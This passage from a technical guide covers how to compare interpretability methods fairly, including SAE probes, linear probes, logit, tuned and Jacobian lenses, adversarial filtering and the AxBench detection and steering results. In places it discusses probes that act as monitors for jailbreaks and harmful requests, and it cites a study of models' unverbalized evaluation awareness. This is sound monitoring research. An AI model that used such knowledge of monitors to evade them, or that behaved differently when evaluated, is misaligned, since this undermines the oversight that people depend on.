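The weakness was therefore visible on the shifted set but not on the familiar data. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations to measure how much relevant information the SAE loses. This probe scored 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activations on familiar test data, and 0.048 lower on the shifted set. After they fine-tuned the SAE on chat data, the gaps were 0.0024 and 0.039. With only the familiar data, a researcher would have had to treat a difference of about 0.002 as meaningful to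 notice any loss.

Researchers could not use the same set to rank the strongest methods, because no other method could beat the linear probe by more than 0.001. Smith and colleagues speculated that attention probes would also do well on their task, but results on this set could not have shown whether attention probes were better than the linear probe. To compare the two, a researcher would need harder items, or at least a metric such as recall at a very low false-positive rate.

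One likely reason the test set stayed easy is that stronger jailbreaks don't necessarily make harmfulness harder to read from the model. Smith and colleagues put weaker jailbreaks in the training data where they had a choice, to make the test more demanding. But a jailbreak is strong if it gets the model to comply, and a model can comply with a request while still representing it as harmful. Trying a linear probe on the new jailbreaks before building the full set would have revealed the problem.

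They did remove one source of false difficulty. In an early version of the training data, only the harmless requests included questions, so a probe could have learned to look for question marks. They found this flaw by inspecting SAE features, and they acknowledge that cleaning the data probably helped the linear probe as well. Without the cleaning, the linear probe might have scored lower on the shifted set, which would have made the set look harder than it was.

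### Four hard regimes

In most of their experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues made the learning problem harder but did not change the test items. For each of their 113 datasets, they first chose the best of five ordinary classifiers by validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and chose again. The difference in test AUROC is what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available.

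This procedure works only if the validation data resemble the test data. Under label noise, some validation labels are wrong too, and under covariate shift (a change in the test texts), the validation texts don't reflect the change. Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression in these two settings.

| Regime | What changed | SAE probes relative to baselines |
|---|---|---|
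| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; slightly lower average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain at any noise level |
| Covariate shift | Test texts for 8 datasets, 300 items each | Often lower |

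When they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression in every regime, the SAE probes had the lower average in each.

The scarce-data regime also had a ceiling effect. With very few examples, most methods had a perfect validation AUROC, so validation could not identify the best one. Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes, which is why those probes were chosen so often at the smallest training sizes. The result there partly reflects this rule, but the direct comparison doesn't depend on it and also favoured the baselines. A researcher could avoid such ties by choosing the method with the lowest validation log loss.

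Some other choices could have affected the comparison. All the main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because the baselines did best there, which may have put SAE probes at a disadvantage on concepts that a few features capture better at another layer. But Kantamneni and colleagues chose the SAEs and the number of features partly by average test AUROC. They describe this as a slight leak, and it would favour the SAE probes.

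### Why better baselines erased the gains

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed a baseline on one dataset. Their probes used each feature's highest value across all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token, so they tried Bricken's approach on a random sample of their own datasets.

SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token but the baselines could still use only the last one. When Kantamneni and colleagues added an attention probe to the baselines so that they could use every token too, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

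For example, on a dataset of New York City place names, logistic regression on the last token identified places in Manhattan with an AUROC of 0.780, and the best SAE probe reached 0.805. The attention probe, which doesn't use an SAE, reached 0.872.

These win rates come from few datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a sample of 60, but their results table lists 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 of those 46. Logistic regression on the last token had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on 21 of them, so no method could have beaten it by more than 0.01 on those. Most of the evidence about which method is better comes from the other 25.

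*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* cautions against attributing all the disagreement between SAE probing studies to how they combine tokens, because the studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that ordinary probes also outperform SAE probes on synthetic activations with known features, so the gap isn't confined to noisy real-world labels. Logistic regression had an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. (F1 is high only if a detector both finds most positives and raises few false alarms.) The logistic regressions had an average AUROC of 0.9999, so even a perfect method would have looked tied with them on that metric.

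Later work has often returned to the easier setting. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) evaluates new SAE designs on the 113 datasets under standard conditions and reports accuracy averaged over all of them. If a design improved accuracy by 0.02 on a tenth of the datasets and changed nothing elsewhere, the average would rise by 0.002, half the smallest difference Chanin could reliably detect on these datasets with one SAE feature.

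### Harder or merely different

Only two of the eight test sets in the covariate-shift regime were more extreme versions of the original tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues made three others by translating the texts, and the last three by altering names or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. A score can fall on translated or altered texts for reasons unrelated to how hard the concept is to read.

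One possible reason is that the scores shift while the threshold stays fixed. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for negatives and 3 for positives. With a threshold of 1.5, its accuracy is 93%. If every score rises by 1 on longer texts, the probe flags 31% of negatives instead of 7%, and accuracy drops to 84%. AUROC stays at 0.98 because the order of the scores hasn't changed. In a deployed monitor, these false alarms are real failures, so it makes sense to keep the old threshold, as Kramár and colleagues did. For comparing how well methods read a concept, it is better to report AUROC too, or to reset every method's threshold on a separate sample of the harder data.

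Translating a test set can also change what the label means. In one translated task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on the original English texts and 0.64 on French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. If the concept is a room in a house, the feature failed to generalise, but if it is the English phrase, the feature matched the training labels and the French test set measures something else. The researcher has to settle the definition before training, and should ideally include training examples that distinguish the two meanings.

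Finally, the harder inputs may contain less information about the concept, which lowers the ceiling for every method. A researcher can check for this by training a probe on separate items of the harder kind. If that probe scores well, the information is present and the original probe failed to transfer. Mallen and colleagues ran this check and found that probes trained on the correct answers to Bob's prompts had an AUROC of about 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The activations on Bob's prompts therefore contained almost as much information about the truth as those on Alice's. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the probe might be too weak or have too little training data.

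### Filtering out the easy items

Instead of writing harder items, a researcher can use adversarial filtering, which means starting with a large set and keeping only the items that some method gets wrong. This takes little work, but it necessarily lowers the score of the method used to filter, and part of that drop is noise.

Suppose a probe always gets the same 700 of 1,000 items right and the same 100 wrong. On the other 200, each new fit of the probe has a 50% chance of being right, so its average accuracy is 80%. A researcher fits the probe once and keeps the roughly 200 items it gets wrong. About half of these are items the probe always gets wrong, and the rest are items this fit happened to get wrong. The first fit scores 0% on this set, but a second fit of the same probe gets about 50 of the 200 right, or 25%.

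This is regression to the mean, in which items chosen for an extreme result on a noisy measurement give a less extreme result when measured again. If the second fit had used a different method of the same quality, that method would have looked 25 points better than the first.

Fitting the probe several times removes most of this noise. If the researcher keeps only the items that five separate fits all get wrong, about 106 remain, and a sixth fit gets only 3% of them right. For a nonlinear probe, changing the random seed is often enough to produce a different fit, and Kramár and colleagues found large differences between seeds. But regularised logistic regression has a single best solution for a given training set, so each new fit needs a new sample of training data.

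Even with repeated fitting, the filter can still be unfair to the probe, because the 100 items the probe always gets wrong may be hard only for that probe. Phang and colleagues found this bias against models related to their filters.

Samuel Bowman and George Dahl made a broader objection in a 2021 position paper, *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They argued that adversarially built test sets guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities a benchmark should measure. They called instead for better task design, more reliable labels and larger test sets. Their argument about language benchmarks also applies to readouts, since a test set built from one probe's errors may mainly measure how other methods differ from that probe.

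A grammar dataset in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues shows how much a selected subset can mislead. They suspected that many labels were wrong, so they asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority vote as the correct label. The new label differed from the original for 25% of the sentences. Logistic regression, a probe on 128 SAE features and a single SAE feature were about equally accurate when measured against the new labels. On only the sentences whose labels had changed, the single feature did best and logistic regression did worst.

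Testing on only those sentences penalises the methods that learned the original labels most closely, because the labels disagree with the vote on every one of them. A researcher who did this might conclude that the single feature is the best detector of grammatical errors even if the methods are equally accurate overall, in which case the single feature must do worse than the others on the remaining 75%.

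If filtering is necessary, the researcher should filter with several methods of different kinds from outside the comparison, as in grading difficulty, and again watch for mislabelled items among those that every method gets wrong. The researcher should then refit these methods and score the selected items again, because the scores used for selection make the set look harder than it is.

It is also important to keep a random, unfiltered sample from the same source and score every method on it. If method A leads on the filtered items and method B on the unfiltered ones, A may be better on hard cases, or the filters may have resembled B. Repeating the selection with a different group of filters would help distinguish these explanations. If A still leads, the choice of filters is less likely to explain its advantage.

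## Comparing lenses on tasks of unequal difficulty

How hard it is for a lens to show a concept depends on the prompt, the layer and the token position, and one lens can work well at a position where another almost always fails.

### Three lenses as one formula

Let h be the activation at layer ℓ and one token position. The model's unembedding matrix W_U turns a final-layer activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "norm" is the rescaling step that comes just before it. All three lenses have the form

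lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Mh + b)),

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lenses differ in the matrix M, and only the tuned lens has a nonzero b.

| Lens | M | b | Where M comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The identity matrix | 0 | No fitting |
| Tuned lens | A_ℓ | b_ℓ | Training to match the model's final next-token probabilities |
| Jacobian lens | J_ℓ | 0 | Averaging the effect of h on final-layer activations |

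The logit lens shows the token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. It works best near the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

Training a tuned lens minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the lens's output and the model's final output. The Jacobian lens instead uses

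J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

The derivative describes how a small change in the activation at position t changes the final-layer activation at position t′. The average covers positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and many prompts. It measures what an activation tends to make the model output, at the same position or later.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show what this average means when h follows a normal distribution. It then equals J_ℓ = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹, the slope of the best linear prediction of y from h, where y is the average final-layer activation from the current position onwards. In this case the Jacobian lens is also a fitted predictor, but it predicts the average of present and future final states instead of the next token. Real activations aren't normally distributed, and Yan and colleagues found that the error grows with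 distance from the final layer. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) also objects that a derivative holds only near one activation, and that an average of many derivatives need not behave like any of them. Because of these limits, the evidence for the lens comes mainly from tests.

### Six families of prompts

The main comparison is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that does not appear in the prompt and is not the predicted output. The table gives typical examples from the six families of prompts.

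| Family | Prompt | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | The number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider |
| Multilingual | A question in Chinese asking for the opposite of "small" | the English word "big" |
| Order of operations | (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 21, then 42 |
| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, ending in "night" | a planned rhyme, such as "fight" |
| Typo | A sentence containing "resturant" | restaurant |
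| Association | A woman can't shop without strangers pointing phones at her | fame |

Gurnee and colleagues read each prompt at one position chosen in advance and computed pass@k at any layer for a range of k. They scored each lens by the area under the curve of pass@k against log k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1.

This area has a simple meaning. If the best rank of an intermediate at any layer is r, it counts as recovered for every k from r up to the largest value, K. The score is therefore approximately the average over intermediates of

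max(0, 1 − log r / log K).

With K = 1,000, for example, an intermediate contributes 1 at rank 1, 0.67 at rank 10, and 0.33 at rank 100. This leaves more room for improvement near the top than pass@10, which treats ranks 1 and 10 alike. It still has a floor, because ranks of 1,001 and 100,000 both contribute zero.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six families. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and scored almost zero on association and poetry. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside reviewer found this comparison persuasive and replicated the paper's core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

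### Why the tuned lens scored near zero

The period or line break after the reading position hurts the tuned lens on association and poetry, but the lens also has a problem that affects every prompt family. It is trained to reproduce the model's final next-token probabilities at every layer, and the intermediates differ from the predicted output by design. As the lens gets closer to its training objective, it can therefore reveal less about the intermediates. A perfect tuned lens could rank them no higher than the model's own output does.

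On a question about the color of the fourth planet from the Sun, the tuned lens showed the answer, "red", from 38% of the model's depth onwards. "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. On a poetry prompt, it showed whitespace.

The other two lenses recovered more at the same positions, so the task is hard for the tuned lens because of what it learned to do. Results from Yan and colleagues count against attributing the difficulty to its focus on the immediate next token, even though the Jacobian lens differs in also covering later positions. On Qwen3-8B, they built a Jacobian lens from only the effect of each position on its own output, and counted the combinations of layer and position at which the intermediate was in the top 10. This restricted lens scored 4.72 on association and 18.84 on poetry, compared with 4.70 and 19.54 for the full lens.

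A more likely explanation is that predicting the next token differs from measuring an activation's effect on it. An activation can make "fame" slightly more probable while a period remains by far the most probable next token. A derivative detects that small increase, but a prediction of the next token need not show it. Yan and colleagues counted hits at every position and did not test a tuned lens, so their result supports this explanation without proving it.

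The tuned lens's constant b adds to the problem. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity, so its advantage over the logit lens in predicting the next token came from b. Because b is the same for every input, it can improve average predictions without providing any information about the prompt.

The low score is therefore a weakness for anyone who wants to read intermediate concepts, but it isn't evidence that the tuned lens predicts badly. Two checks would show how much the reading position matters. One is to compute pass@k for the model's own final output, which is the score a lens would get by repeating that output. The other is to read the same prompts at their last content word. If the tuned lens then improves much more than the other lenses, the original position explains much of its low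 score.

### Interventions and next-token prediction

Because a word can rank highly in a lens without playing a part in the model's computation, Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lenses by intervention. They first removed the activation's component along each lens's direction for the intermediate concept. On multihop prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either of the others. They then swapped one intermediate for another. At all three model sizes, swaps along Jacobian directions changed the top answer to the one implied by the new intermediate substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions.

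Neither test uses ranks, so the choice of k and competition from next-token predictions can't affect them. But both tests favor the Jacobian lens. Researchers build that lens from effects on the output, so its directions should change the output more, whether or not they match the intermediate concept. Swapping "spider" for "ant" might work only because the direction for "spider" contains some of the answer, "8". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by comparing swaps of intermediates with swaps of answers at different depths. Swaps of intermediates took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the directions contain more than information about the answer.

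The ranking reversed when the task was to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens did best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this poor result as a feature of a lens that isn't meant to anticipate the output. That interpretation depends on the other tests, since a lens that produces noise would also predict poorly.

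### The same families on a small model

*The Jacobian lens*, an unsigned chapter of an online guide to language models, reports scores on the same six families for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model. Its author fitted the Jacobian lens on 100 Wikipedia passages, which took about 11 hours on a laptop, and published the code. The scores are normalised areas computed from the best rank over 23 layers.

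| Family | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 | 0.349 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 | 0.396 |
| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 | 0.268 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 | 0.219 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.008 |

The Jacobian lens scores higher in all six comparisons, but the poetry result adds almost no evidence that it is better. With 50 intermediates, moving just one from out of range to first place would raise the average by 1/50, or 0.02, which is more than twice the difference on poetry. The association scores have a ratio of almost 18, but their difference is only 0.050, which two or three such moves out of 50 would produce.

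On Sonnet 4.5, poetry was one of the families with a large gap between these lenses, so the near-tie on the small model looks like a floor effect. The small model may not plan its rhymes, or it may plan them in a form that neither lens can read. Poetry also has an uncertain ceiling, because several words can complete a rhyme. If the expected word is "fight" and the model plans "light", a lens that correctly shows "light" gets no credit. Researchers could remove much of this error by having the model finish each couplet and using its own rhyme as the target.

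The order of difficulty also varies across studies. On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues also found the lowest score on association (4.70), but poetry scored second highest (19.54), behind multilingual (40.07). They used a larger model and a different metric, which counts hits over every layer and position, so longer prompts give more chances for a hit. Their results don't show whether the larger model or the metric raised poetry above the floor.

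They also show that a change to a lens can help on some families and not on others. When they built the Jacobian lens from only the 20% of position pairs with the strongest effects, the average score rose from 18.71 to 22.14. Most of that gain came from the multilingual, typo and order of operations families, while the multihop score fell from 16.58 to 16.35.

### Replications that score next-token prediction

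Some replications use next-token agreement, the measure on which Gurnee and colleagues found the Jacobian lens weakest. *JLence*, a personal reproduction on four small open models, reports how often each lens's top word matches the model's own. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens in the middle layers. On the 7B version, the Jacobian lens led in those layers, but at layer 19, for example, both scores were close to zero (0.107 for the Jacobian lens and 0.027 for the logit lens).

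On another test, the lenses differed sharply even on the 1.5B model. The model had to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" near the top by layers 7 to 13, while the logit lens ranked it between 173 and 7,962 in the middle layers. This is only one prompt, and "Paris" is a poor target because it is the answer and because the words "Eiffel Tower" suggest it directly. The true intermediate concept, "France", reached first place in the Jacobian lens at layer 6.

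An informal replication on GPT-2, by a newcomer to the field, found no advantage for the Jacobian lens. The first test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the lenses differed by a single rank. Fitting the small model's lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't change the outcome.

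That result agrees with the original paper's ranking on next-token prediction. The second result is harder to reconcile with the paper, because the test scored tokens up to five positions ahead, where the Jacobian lens should have an advantage. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens scored 8 to 9 nats worse than the logit lens, which corresponds to probabilities several thousand times lower. But neither test measured how well the lenses detect unspoken intermediates, and earlier research found that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

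The same replication also produced a false win. When only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian matrix were kept, the lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but across all 60 prompts it had only nine different top words, all generic filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged to a few GPT-2 coordinates with extremely large values, similar to the massive activations that disrupted sparse autoencoders.

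Common tokens are often the correct next token, so a lens that always shows them can get a good rank without reading anything from the model. A list of the most frequent tokens, scored like the lenses, would provide a floor for such tests. Counting the different top words a lens produces is another quick check. Common tokens are much less of a problem when the target is an unspoken content word, such as "spider".

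### One layer or any layer

Searching all layers makes a task easier, which can hide a real difference between lenses. The R-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens, provides an example. It uses the same formula, but treats some nonlinear parts of each layer, such as the divisor in normalisation, as constants when computing derivatives backwards through the model. This is meant to keep errors from building up over many layers.

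The R-lens's creators tested it on prompts like those in all six families except order of operations, and kept only the multihop and multilingual questions that the model could answer. They computed pass@10 separately at each layer and averaged the results. In both architectures they tested, the R-lens had no advantage over the Jacobian lens on the smallest model but beat it on all the others, and its lead tended to grow with model size.

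For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the Jacobian lens showed it at layer 14. Both lenses get full credit if pass@10 counts a match at any layer. Most concepts that the R-lens showed early also appeared in the Jacobian lens at later layers, so an any-layer score would have hidden much of the difference between the lenses.

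Averaging over layers creates the opposite problem. A lens that finds every intermediate, but only at 5 of 25 layers, scores 0.20. A researcher might take that for weak performance, even though the intermediates may be present only at those layers.

An early hit can also reflect a simple association. The R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4 for the name "Jordan", before much computation could have happened. Its creators therefore removed the directions for intermediates in 30 multihop questions and sampled each question eight times. Removing R-lens directions from all layers lowered accuracy more than removing Jacobian or logit directions did. When they removed directions only from the first half of the layers, this no longer held for two of the models.

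For lenses, depth acts much like task difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues found that all three lenses gave mostly uninterpretable output in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian lens began to recover intermediates at about 38% of the depth, and the logit lens became useful at about 62%. In the last few layers, all three showed the next token. Comparing the lenses at a fixed early layer would therefore produce a floor effect, and comparing them at the final layer would force a tie. *Silent Dissent* (2026) leaves out the last layer because the logit and Jacobian lenses are identical there.

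The layer can change a comparison on small models too. In the tests on Qwen3.5-0.8B, the Jacobian lens ranked 59.5% of intermediates better than the logit lens did at layer 17, but only 15.8% in the early layers. It makes sense to plot the score at every layer. If the comparison needs one layer per lens, the researcher should choose each layer using separate prompts.

### Position and target words

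In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and placed a row of meaningless dots before the answer. The logit lens showed the first number mostly at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in late layers just before the answer. A researcher who read only one position would have missed at least one of these values.

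A Jacobian lens peaked at the same layers and positions as the logit lens for all three numbers, and their accuracies were within 2 points of each other. This near-tie is consistent with the results on Sonnet 4.5, because a comparison at the peak leaves out the layers where the logit lens fails. Brauer and colleagues also counted only number tokens, which removes the many other words that might outrank the right number.

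Results from their decoding method, which uses the logit lens, also show the effect of k. Across four tasks and two models, the intermediate value was among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of examples. When a language model acting as a judge picked the value from the top 50, recovery rose to between 82% and 94%. The judge could have guessed values from its knowledge of the task, so Brauer and colleagues also gave it lists without the true values. They concluded that the gain came from values that were in the lists.

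The choice of target can cause a floor effect. All three lenses rank single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues chose intermediates that are single tokens. "Photosynthesis" spans several tokens, so the Jacobian lens could at best return the fragment "phot". Counting fragments as hits raises the score but makes it less certain that a hit reflects the intended concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that "photo" could stand for photoperiodism or another word.

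*Silent Dissent* scores a name by the best rank among the first tokens of its main words, after removing tokens that two roles in the same item share. Removing them prevents one token from counting as evidence for two different people or places. A name with three main words still gets three chances at a good rank, compared with one for a single-word name.

For abstract concepts, the choice of words can decide whether a lens appears to work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a Jacobian lens to predict whether a model will emit a particular marker. The median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.531, close to chance, with one set of target words and 0.717 with an extended list. The first list alone would have been misleading on BBH, where the extended list raised the score from 0.542 to 0.777. On Triggers, even the extended list reached only 0.516. In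 a fair comparison, every lens is scored with the same word list, fixed in advance.

### Chance hits when searching many layers

Suppose that a lens ranks a vocabulary of V tokens at random, independently at each of n places. The chance that one particular token appears in the top k at least once is

1 − (1 − k/V)ⁿ.

The table uses V = 150,000. Its last column covers 25 layers at each of 20 positions, or 500 places.

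| k | One layer | Any of 25 layers | Any of 25 layers and 20 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 1.7% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 15% | 96% |

Under this model, pass@10 at one position almost never gives a hit by chance. Searching every position with k = 100 gives a hit by chance more than a quarter of the time, and accepting any of three words for the concept raises that to 63%.

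Real lenses favor words related to the prompt, so a related word that the model never used can appear much more often than the k/V expected from random ranking. If such a word has a 2% chance of a hit at each layer, the chance of at least one hit over 25 independent layers is 40%. Nearby layers usually show similar words, which lowers this figure toward the 2% it would be if every layer gave the same list. The size of the reduction can differ between lenses. A lens whose top ten changes completely at every layer shows up to 250 different words, while one that repeats the same list shows ten. The tuned lens tends to show the eventual output at many layers in a row, so it probably gets fewer lucky hits than the others.

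Measuring the chance rate is better than assuming it. A researcher can score each prompt against the intermediate of another prompt in the same family, for example by looking for "spider" in the question about the fourth planet, while keeping the layers, positions, k and accepted word forms the same. Gurnee and colleagues ran a control of this kind in a separate experiment, where they told models to think about a concept while copying unrelated text. Without that instruction, the concept almost never reached the top of the Jacobian lens.

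Correcting for chance hits can change which lens scores higher. Suppose lens A finds 60% of the true intermediates and 20% of the mismatched ones, while lens B finds 55% and 5%. For each lens, the first figure is the raw score s and the second is the chance rate c. If chance hits are independent of real ones, the real rate t satisfies s = t + (1 − t)c, so t = (s − c)/(1 − c). This gives 50% for lens A and about 53% for lens B.

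Chance also matters for the lowest scores on Qwen3.5-0.8B. Random rankings at 25 independent layers would give an expected normalised area of about 0.023 if k runs up to 1,000, and about 0.004 if it stops at 100. The poetry scores were 0.039 and 0.031, so chance could account for much of them with the higher limit but little with the lower one. A real lens can also score below the random figure, as the logit lens did on association, with 0.003. Rescoring the poetry prompts with mismatched rhymes would show whether either lens had read anything from them.

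## Comparing concept detection and steering

A direction that reveals a concept in a model's activations may do little to make the model express that concept when a researcher adds the direction to the activations. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested the same methods on both detection and steering. They used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with two layers per model and 500 concepts per layer. Other language models had written the concepts, which are short descriptions of SAE features, such as "References to academic papers and their formatting".

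### How AxBench makes its examples

GPT-4o mini, a small commercial language model, first sorts each concept into one of three genres: text, code or mathematics. The benchmark then needs three kinds of example.

- Positives: GPT-4o mini answers instructions from the concept's genre and works the concept into each answer.
- Random negatives: the Gemma model that is to be steered answers instructions from all three genres, with no mention of any concept. All concepts share these answers.
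- Hard negatives: GPT-4o mini lists words related to the concept, finds an unrelated meaning for each, and writes an answer that uses the word in that other meaning. For the concept "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts", a hard negative might discuss the roots of a plant.

Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 76 test examples. The test examples include 36 positives, 36 random negatives and roughly four hard negatives per concept. The training set has no hard negatives.

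The random negatives differ from the positives in ways unrelated to the concept. A different model wrote them, and for a code concept most of them aren't about code. A detector that recognised only GPT-4o mini's writing style would rank every positive above all 36 random negatives and perform at chance on the four hard ones, giving an AUROC of (36 + 4 × 0.5)/40 = 0.95. That is higher than the average AUROC of any method Wu and colleagues tested.

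### Detection scores near the top

The table gives the average AUROC over concepts. The last column averages all four layers.

| Method | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen on training data (SAE-A) | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
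| Bag of words | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.912 |
| LAT | 0.572 | 0.725 | 0.712 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |
| PCA | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.652 |

DiffMean subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. The supervised steering vector is trained only for steering. LAT and PCA use the main direction of variation in the activations. Two other gradient-based methods scored below 0.5.

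Seven methods score within 0.03 of each other, and Wu and colleagues found no significant difference among the top three. One of the seven is a bag-of-words baseline, which only counts how often each word appears. With its score of 0.914 as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, DiffMean covers about a third of the range between them and SAE-A almost none. Both shares would be somewhat larger if label errors lower the ceiling.

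The tie at the top is partly a ceiling effect, but the average in the last column also cancels differences between layers. At layer 20 of the larger model, ReFT-r1 beats the linear probe by 0.033. At layer 31, it scores 0.073 lower than the probe and falls below the bag of words.

The two SAE rows use the same autoencoder, but choosing the feature by its performance on the training examples instead of by its label raises the average from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the label row's low score therefore comes from a poor match between features and their descriptions.

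Wu and colleagues also made the test more realistic by adding 3,600 negatives per concept, so that only about 1% of examples were positive. The methods, now scored by F1, ranked in much the same order. This made positives rarer, but it didn't add negatives that resemble them.

### Ten concepts and 48 hard negatives

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) reran the detection test on ten AxBench concepts at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Their method, HARP, is a language-model agent that can search 26 million stored activations and the text around them. To detect a concept, HARP writes 25 pairs of sentences, one with the concept and one without, and takes the difference in average activations. Its detector is therefore a form of DiffMean that uses examples HARP writes itself. They compared HARP with the SAE feature whose label defines the concept and with an activation oracle,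 a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations.

| Method | AUROC, all negatives | AUROC, hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| SAE feature | 0.704 | 0.693 |

HARP and the oracle have similar scores on all negatives, but HARP scores 0.10 higher on the hard ones. The ten concepts have a total of 720 positives and random negatives, but only 48 hard negatives. From these counts, we can estimate that HARP scores about 0.90 on the random negatives and the oracle about 0.89, so nearly all of HARP's advantage comes from the 48 hard texts.

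Each concept has between two and eight hard negatives. If a concept has only two and one of them outranks every positive, its AUROC is at most 0.5. If detector scores follow normal distributions, an AUROC of 0.856 from 36 positives and five negatives has a standard error of about 0.09, and the average of ten such concepts has a standard error of about 0.03. The gap of 0.10 is probably real for these concepts, while the gap of 0.015 on all negatives is about one standard error. Neither calculation accounts for how much the results would change with ten other concepts.

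This test can distinguish a detector that confuses related texts from one that doesn't, but it can't rank strong detectors. The top three methods in the original study average within 0.004 of each other, and 500 concepts per layer weren't enough to separate them. The comparison also lacks a surface baseline, although the bag of words averaged 0.912 over 500 concepts at the same layer.

A better test set would have dozens of hard negatives per concept. It would also replace the random negatives with GPT-4o mini's answers to the same instructions as the positives, but without the concept. This would remove the clues from style and genre.

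### The same methods on steering

Wu and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of each method's direction to its activations while it answered ordinary instructions. Another language model graded the answers out of 2. The table shows the average steering scores beside the detection scores. The steering averages come from the leaderboard on Stanford NLP's *AxBench* page as of November 2025, which includes results from later papers.

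| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | – | 0.917 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| RePS | – | 0.720 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE, filtered features | – | 0.508 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

DiffMean, ReFT-r1 and the linear probe score almost the same on detection, but on steering ReFT-r1 scores more than twice as high as DiffMean and more than five times as high as the probe. SAE features chosen for detection (SAE-A) detect concepts far better than SAE features chosen by their labels, but steer slightly worse.

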